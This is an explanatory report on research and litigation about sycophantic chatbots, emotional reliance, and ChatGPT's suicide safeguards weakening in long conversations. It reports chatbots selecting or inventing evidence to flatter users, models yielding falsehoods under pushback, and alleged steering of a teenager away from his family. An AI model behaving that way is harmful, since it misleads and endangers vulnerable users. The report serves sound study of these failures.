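*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates how a sycophantic chatbot could lead someone into a false belief. The simulated user starts out undecided about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, and the more strongly she believes it, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports the opinion she just stated.

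The user reasons perfectly but assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each reply shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 toward the true answer or the false one. Once replies for the false answer outnumber those for the true one by 12, she is over 99% sure that the false answer is correct. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Such spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common when just 10% of replies were sycophantic, and happened in half of the conversations when every reply was.

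A chatbot that made up claims at random caused fewer spirals than one that made up claims to please the user, so false information was only part of the problem. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true statements reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Warning the user about sycophancy also helped. A warned user was still at higher risk when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, but at higher rates she tended to notice the sycophancy and stop trusting the chatbot.

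Chandra and colleagues limit their claims to how people form beliefs, which is very different from suicide risk. Their simulated user has no moods, family or sources of information besides the chatbot, and it never acts on its beliefs. A real person's belief that nobody at home would understand them might strengthen in a similar way, but their risk of suicide also depends on illness, past attempts and events that no chatbot controls.

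Cheng and colleagues' experiments are closer to the parents' allegation that ChatGPT steered Adam away from his family. People who had discussed a personal conflict with the sycophantic model were less willing to take steps to repair it. The model was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. But the researchers measured what people said they would do after using the model, not whether they withdrew from anyone over months.

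OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the most relevant experiment on emotional reliance. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Those who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

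But people chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The MIT Media Lab says in its summary that these correlations are "not causal." The study had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers did not vary how sycophantic the model was. The randomized comparisons gave mixed results. Personal conversations, for instance, left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than conversations on topics they chose.

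The participants also used ChatGPT far less than Adam did. They averaged about 5 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28. Adam's reported average of 3.7 hours is about eight times the heaviest user's, so the study provides little evidence about someone in his position. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analyzed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content, which suggests that users like Adam matter a good deal.

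OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With some 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

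OpenAI warns that behavior this rare is hard to measure. If its detection system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those mistakes would account for two-thirds of the 0.15%. The system could also miss people who rely on ChatGPT heavily without saying so. The estimate dates from after GPT-5's launch, so the share may have been different when Adam was using GPT-4o. In the same post, OpenAI reported that experts found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance.

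### The retirement of GPT-4o

Some users objected strongly to losing GPT-4o. OpenAI planned to shut it down when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but kept it available to paying customers after protests. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Users begged Altman to reconsider, flooded the live chat of a podcast on which he appeared, and tried to build their own copies of the model.

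OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries refer to hundreds of millions of users, so the true number could be several times higher.

Some of these people may have been emotionally reliant on GPT-4o in the harmful sense, but missing it isn't enough to show that. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said isolated or neurodivergent users might benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot. She also thought some would grieve for it as they would for a friend. Many of the protesters said they missed the model's warmth. Warmth is different from sycophancy, but OpenAI can't tell from a thumbs-up which of the two a user liked.

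## Whether safeguards weaken in long conversations

On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. The company wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. In its example, ChatGPT refers someone to a suicide hotline at the first mention of suicidal intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

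OpenAI did not say which models had this problem, how many messages it took, how often it happened or why. The company wrote only that it had learned of the problem "over time," which is weak evidence of what it knew before Adam died in April. In the amended complaint, the parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, argue that OpenAI concealed a known flaw and admitted it only because of the lawsuit.

### Possible causes

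Nobody outside OpenAI has established why safeguards would weaken, and the usual explanations are partly conjecture.

One reason safeguards might weaken in long conversations is that developers train and test models mostly on short exchanges. A model that has learned from thousands of single questions about self-harm may handle such a question well when it opens a conversation and badly when it comes after 300 friendly messages. This is a guess about GPT-4o's training, since OpenAI has not published the data. There is more evidence about the tests. In the original complaint, the Raines' lawyers alleged that OpenAI relied mainly on single prompts. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the complaint at length.

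The lawyers infer this from scores that OpenAI published with GPT-5. GPT-4o responded safely to 100% of single prompts asking for self-harm instructions, but scored 73.5% on a newer evaluation that uses whole conversations. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the same scores and calls the newer conversations "highly multi-turn and less straightforward." They were therefore harder as well as longer, so the scores alone can't show how much of the drop came from length. The scores prove that OpenAI had a single-prompt test, but the lawyers can't conclude from them that it ran no others before launching GPT-4o.

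Earlier replies may also shape later ones. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation so far, including its own words. If it has spent hours writing as a close friend who never lectures, a sudden formal warning is a less natural continuation, and one bad answer makes another more likely. It is well established that models work this way, but not how much this weakens safeguards. OpenAI tests for the possibility, and its system card for GPT-5.1 describes very long test conversations "seeded with undesired behavior from past models."

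Filters could fail for a different reason, which is that they judge each message separately. "Nobody will have to worry about that next week" seems harmless on its own but alarming to someone who has read the previous hundred messages. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's technology could analyze whole conversations and would have recognized the pattern in Adam's, but gives no source for this. In August 2025, OpenAI said its filters sometimes missed content they should have blocked because they underestimated how serious a message was, which could happen as easily early in a conversation as late in one.

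The danger can also span separate chats. In the same post, OpenAI said it was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another. ChatGPT's memory function carried some personal details between Adam's chats, but it is unclear how reliably it carried warnings.

### More chances to fail, or a rising failure rate

A long conversation is more likely to go wrong than a short one even if the safeguards never weaken. Suppose a man with a peanut allergy asks a chatbot for recipes, and each reply has a 0.1% chance of overlooking the allergy, regardless of what happened in the others. The chance of at least one dangerous recipe in *n* replies is 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is about 2% over 20 replies and 63% over 1,000, although the risk in each reply stays the same.

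Degradation means that the chance of any given reply containing a dangerous recipe rises as the conversation goes on. If that chance rose from 0.1% to 0.5% after the first 100 replies, the chance of at least one dangerous recipe in 1,000 replies would be about 99%.

If long conversations produce more failures only because they contain more replies, splitting 1,000 replies into 50 chats of 20 won't help, and the developer has to lower the failure rate in chats of every length. If the safeguards weaken as a chat grows, starting a new chat should help, at least until it gets long too.

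The number of replies alone could have exposed Adam to considerable risk. Edelson PC says that he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, or roughly 325 replies. At the invented failure rate of 0.1% per reply, the chance of at least one failure on any given day would be about 28%.

### Whether length or pressure causes the failures

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most dramatic figures, from a test of sycophancy. A language model played a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with a chatbot for up to 25 turns, adapting each message to the last reply. The test used 100 questions that contained a false assumption and 100 that relied on a stereotype. A conversation "collapsed" if the chatbot asserted the falsehood or stereotype as a general truth. Excluding one model without post-training, between 0% and 57% of conversations collapsed within 5 turns and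 between 20% and 97% within 25, depending on the model and question type.

These percentages are cumulative, so they would rise even if the risk per turn stayed the same. The results for GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, allow a rough check of whether that risk rose. The model collapsed on 25 of the 100 false assumptions in the first five turns (25%), on 20 of the remaining 75 in the next five (27%), and on 8 of the remaining 55 in the five after that (15%). These rates don't look like degradation, but they aren't good evidence against it, because the conversations that lasted longest were probably the ones in which the model had the easiest position to defend.

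SPINE is more informative about how the models gave way. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning when it gave way, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, so forgetting is a poor explanation for most of them. Models weakened their position after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 20% of appeals to logic. None of the conversations was about suicide, and few real users would argue for 25 turns about a topic like traffic lights.

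Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT itself turn by turn, which is closer to what OpenAI described. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, they ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another model played users caught up in conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience, and research assistants graded every reply. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, the two models referred users to outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end.

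GPT-4o's decline is consistent with weakening safeguards, but there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface. The graders agreed moderately with each other, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviors. A chatbot that refers someone to help at turn 4 hasn't necessarily failed if it doesn't repeat the referral at turn 15. The researchers also used temporary chats without memory. They ran at least part of the study in October 2025, so they may not have tested a version that Adam used.

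Their comparison of interfaces calls nearly everyone else's results into question. Researchers usually test models through an API, the connection that software developers use, because it is cheaper than typing into ChatGPT. But GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT interface as through the API. Results through the API also changed over time. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good in August 2025, and roughly the opposite in October.

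What the user says may matter more than how long the conversation has lasted. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, each up to 20 exchanges long and based on scenarios written by clinicians. When a chatbot offered help or set a limit, they copied the conversation and continued each copy differently, for example by having the teenager accept the offer in one and decline it in another. Since the copies had the same history, length could not explain differences between them.

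When users pushed back on a limit, failures rose by 11.8 percentage points on the rule against diagnosing mental illness and by 9.7 points on medication advice. When users declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points. This increase shrank to 1.6 points when the researchers told the chatbots that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. The same instruction cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but chatbots still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of relevant cases.

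Some of the chatbots' saved reasoning suggests a cause that OpenAI did not mention. When a risk was noted in the reasoning but a step required by the clinicians' criteria was delayed or skipped, the stated reason was almost always that the teenager had refused. A model trained to respect users' wishes may treat "I don't want to call anyone" as a wish to respect. If so, safeguards could appear to weaken with length partly because longer conversations give users more chances to refuse.

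This is still an inference from simulated teenagers, and an automated judge scored the replies. The judge agreed only moderately with clinicians on replies to which a criterion applied. Twenty exchanges are also few compared with months of daily use. None of these studies tests a chatbot with the same message at turn 5 and turn 500, which would be the most direct test of whether safeguards weaken.

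### After a user refuses help

For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each referral up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. The researchers defined persistence as the number of refusals after which the chatbot still recommended outside help.

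Every conversation included a crisis referral, nearly always in the first reply. After that, the chatbots ranged from Claude Opus 5.5, which persisted through an average of 0.01 refusals, to Gemini 3.7 Flash, which persisted through 9.94. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one persisted less. The largest declines were in OpenAI's two pairs, where persistence fell by about half. The older versions in both of Anthropic's pairs were already near zero.

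The table shows how differently three of the chatbots behaved. It doesn't rank their safety, because one chatbot can repeat a hotline number ten times without asking whether the person is in immediate danger, while another can stop giving the number but keep asking.

| Chatbot | Average persistence (out of 10) | Replies asking about safety, during refusals | Replies asking about safety, after the subject changed | Conversations with a new referral after the subject changed |
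|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.94 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.17 | 97.0% | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.01 | 100.0% | 22.7% | 76.0% |

Gatekeeper training, which teaches members of the public to help someone in a suicidal crisis, emphasizes finding out what stops the person from seeking help. The chatbots asked about such barriers in only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help. Nepal and colleagues found that the less persistent chatbots were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is close to what the Raines allege. But a person who has just said no to a hotline might leave if the chatbot keeps suggesting one, and nobody has tested which approach gets more people to accept help.

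The simulated users followed the same script however the chatbot replied, and none had an age or a history. The study also used the API, without the extra instructions and filters that a consumer app may have. Its results are strong evidence that a good first reply is a poor predictor of the next ten, but weaker evidence about what ChatGPT's users see.

### OpenAI's repairs

ChatGPT was already suggesting breaks during very long sessions when OpenAI made its admission. These reminders can reduce exposure if people follow them, but they don't improve the replies people get when they return. OpenAI mentioned the reminders again in October 2025, but it didn't say either time whether they shortened sessions.

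OpenAI made a more substantial fix when it updated ChatGPT's default model, a change that its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates to October 3. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI scored the new version at 91% compliance with its desired behavior, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians who compared replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new version than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also built a set of long conversations that it expected to cause failures, and reported that its latest models stayed above 95% reliability on them.

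That last figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no matching percentage for GPT-4o in its text and doesn't explain whether "reliability" refers to single replies or whole conversations. If 5% of replies failed independently, about 64% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one failure. But OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty and warns that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use. In a chart caption, it says the new model's safety "holds up better over long conversations." This implies that the earlier model's safety held up less well, and it is probably better evidence of real degradation than anything in the outside tests.

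OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes its work on risks that become clear only gradually. The company used new training and "safety summaries," short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later chats. It reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 39% in scenarios spread across several chats.

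OpenAI disclosed no baseline for either gain. A 50% improvement could mean going from 20% safe responses to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. The earlier share cannot have been above two-thirds if the gain is relative, or above half if OpenAI meant percentage points. So seven months after reporting more than 95% reliability on one set of long conversations, OpenAI had another set on which its models had been doing much worse. This suggests that the October figure covered only part of the problem. It doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT had deteriorated, because the tests differed.

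The outside tests partly support OpenAI's account. Kirgis and colleagues found fewer harmful behaviors in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o in the ChatGPT interface. Without the added instruction, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate of the 18 chatbots in SAFE-Teen, at 14%. The drop in persistence is evidence against OpenAI's account, or at least shows that newer versions don't improve on every measure. Nepal and colleagues gave the models no memory of other conversations, so their results can't be used to judge whether the safety summaries work.

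One of OpenAI's own release checks has a related limitation. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model rewrite only the final reply. This is a sensible way to test replies to realistic histories, but it doesn't test whether the new model's own earlier replies would have made the conversation worse.

### Privacy, false alarms and California's rule

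Better detection requires a company to keep and connect more of what people say in crisis. OpenAI says it keeps safety summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, but it does not say how long it keeps them. In its own evaluation, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes. A novelist who spends an evening writing about a character's breakdown could find ChatGPT oddly cautious the next day. Yet a system that ignores earlier conversations is easier to mislead by saying a question is for fiction, a claim Adam reportedly made.

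False alarms are hard to avoid because so few messages involve suicidal thoughts. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a million messages, a hypothetical filter that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would catch 450 of the 500 real cases and raise almost 10,000 false alarms. About 96% of its flags would be wrong.

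Whether that is acceptable depends on what follows a flag. An unnecessary hotline number does the user little harm, but an unnecessary police visit can be dangerous. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reports that some people avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalized involuntarily in a psychiatric ward. It also warns that a chatbot may abandon someone in a crisis by cutting off the conversation, which is a serious objection to the automatic termination the Raines want. OpenAI said in August 2025 that, for privacy reasons, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

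Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), operators must also publish their protocols and remind minors every three hours to take a break. The law requires them to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal notes that it offers no guidance on which methods are suitable.

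It also does not specify what a chatbot should do when the user refuses the referral, which is when Nepal and colleagues' 17 chatbots began to behave differently from one another. From July 2027, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) will require operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. By that measure, a chatbot that repeats a hotline number ten times could look more diligent than one that gives it once and asks what is stopping the person from calling. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals in Adam's chats has the same weakness.
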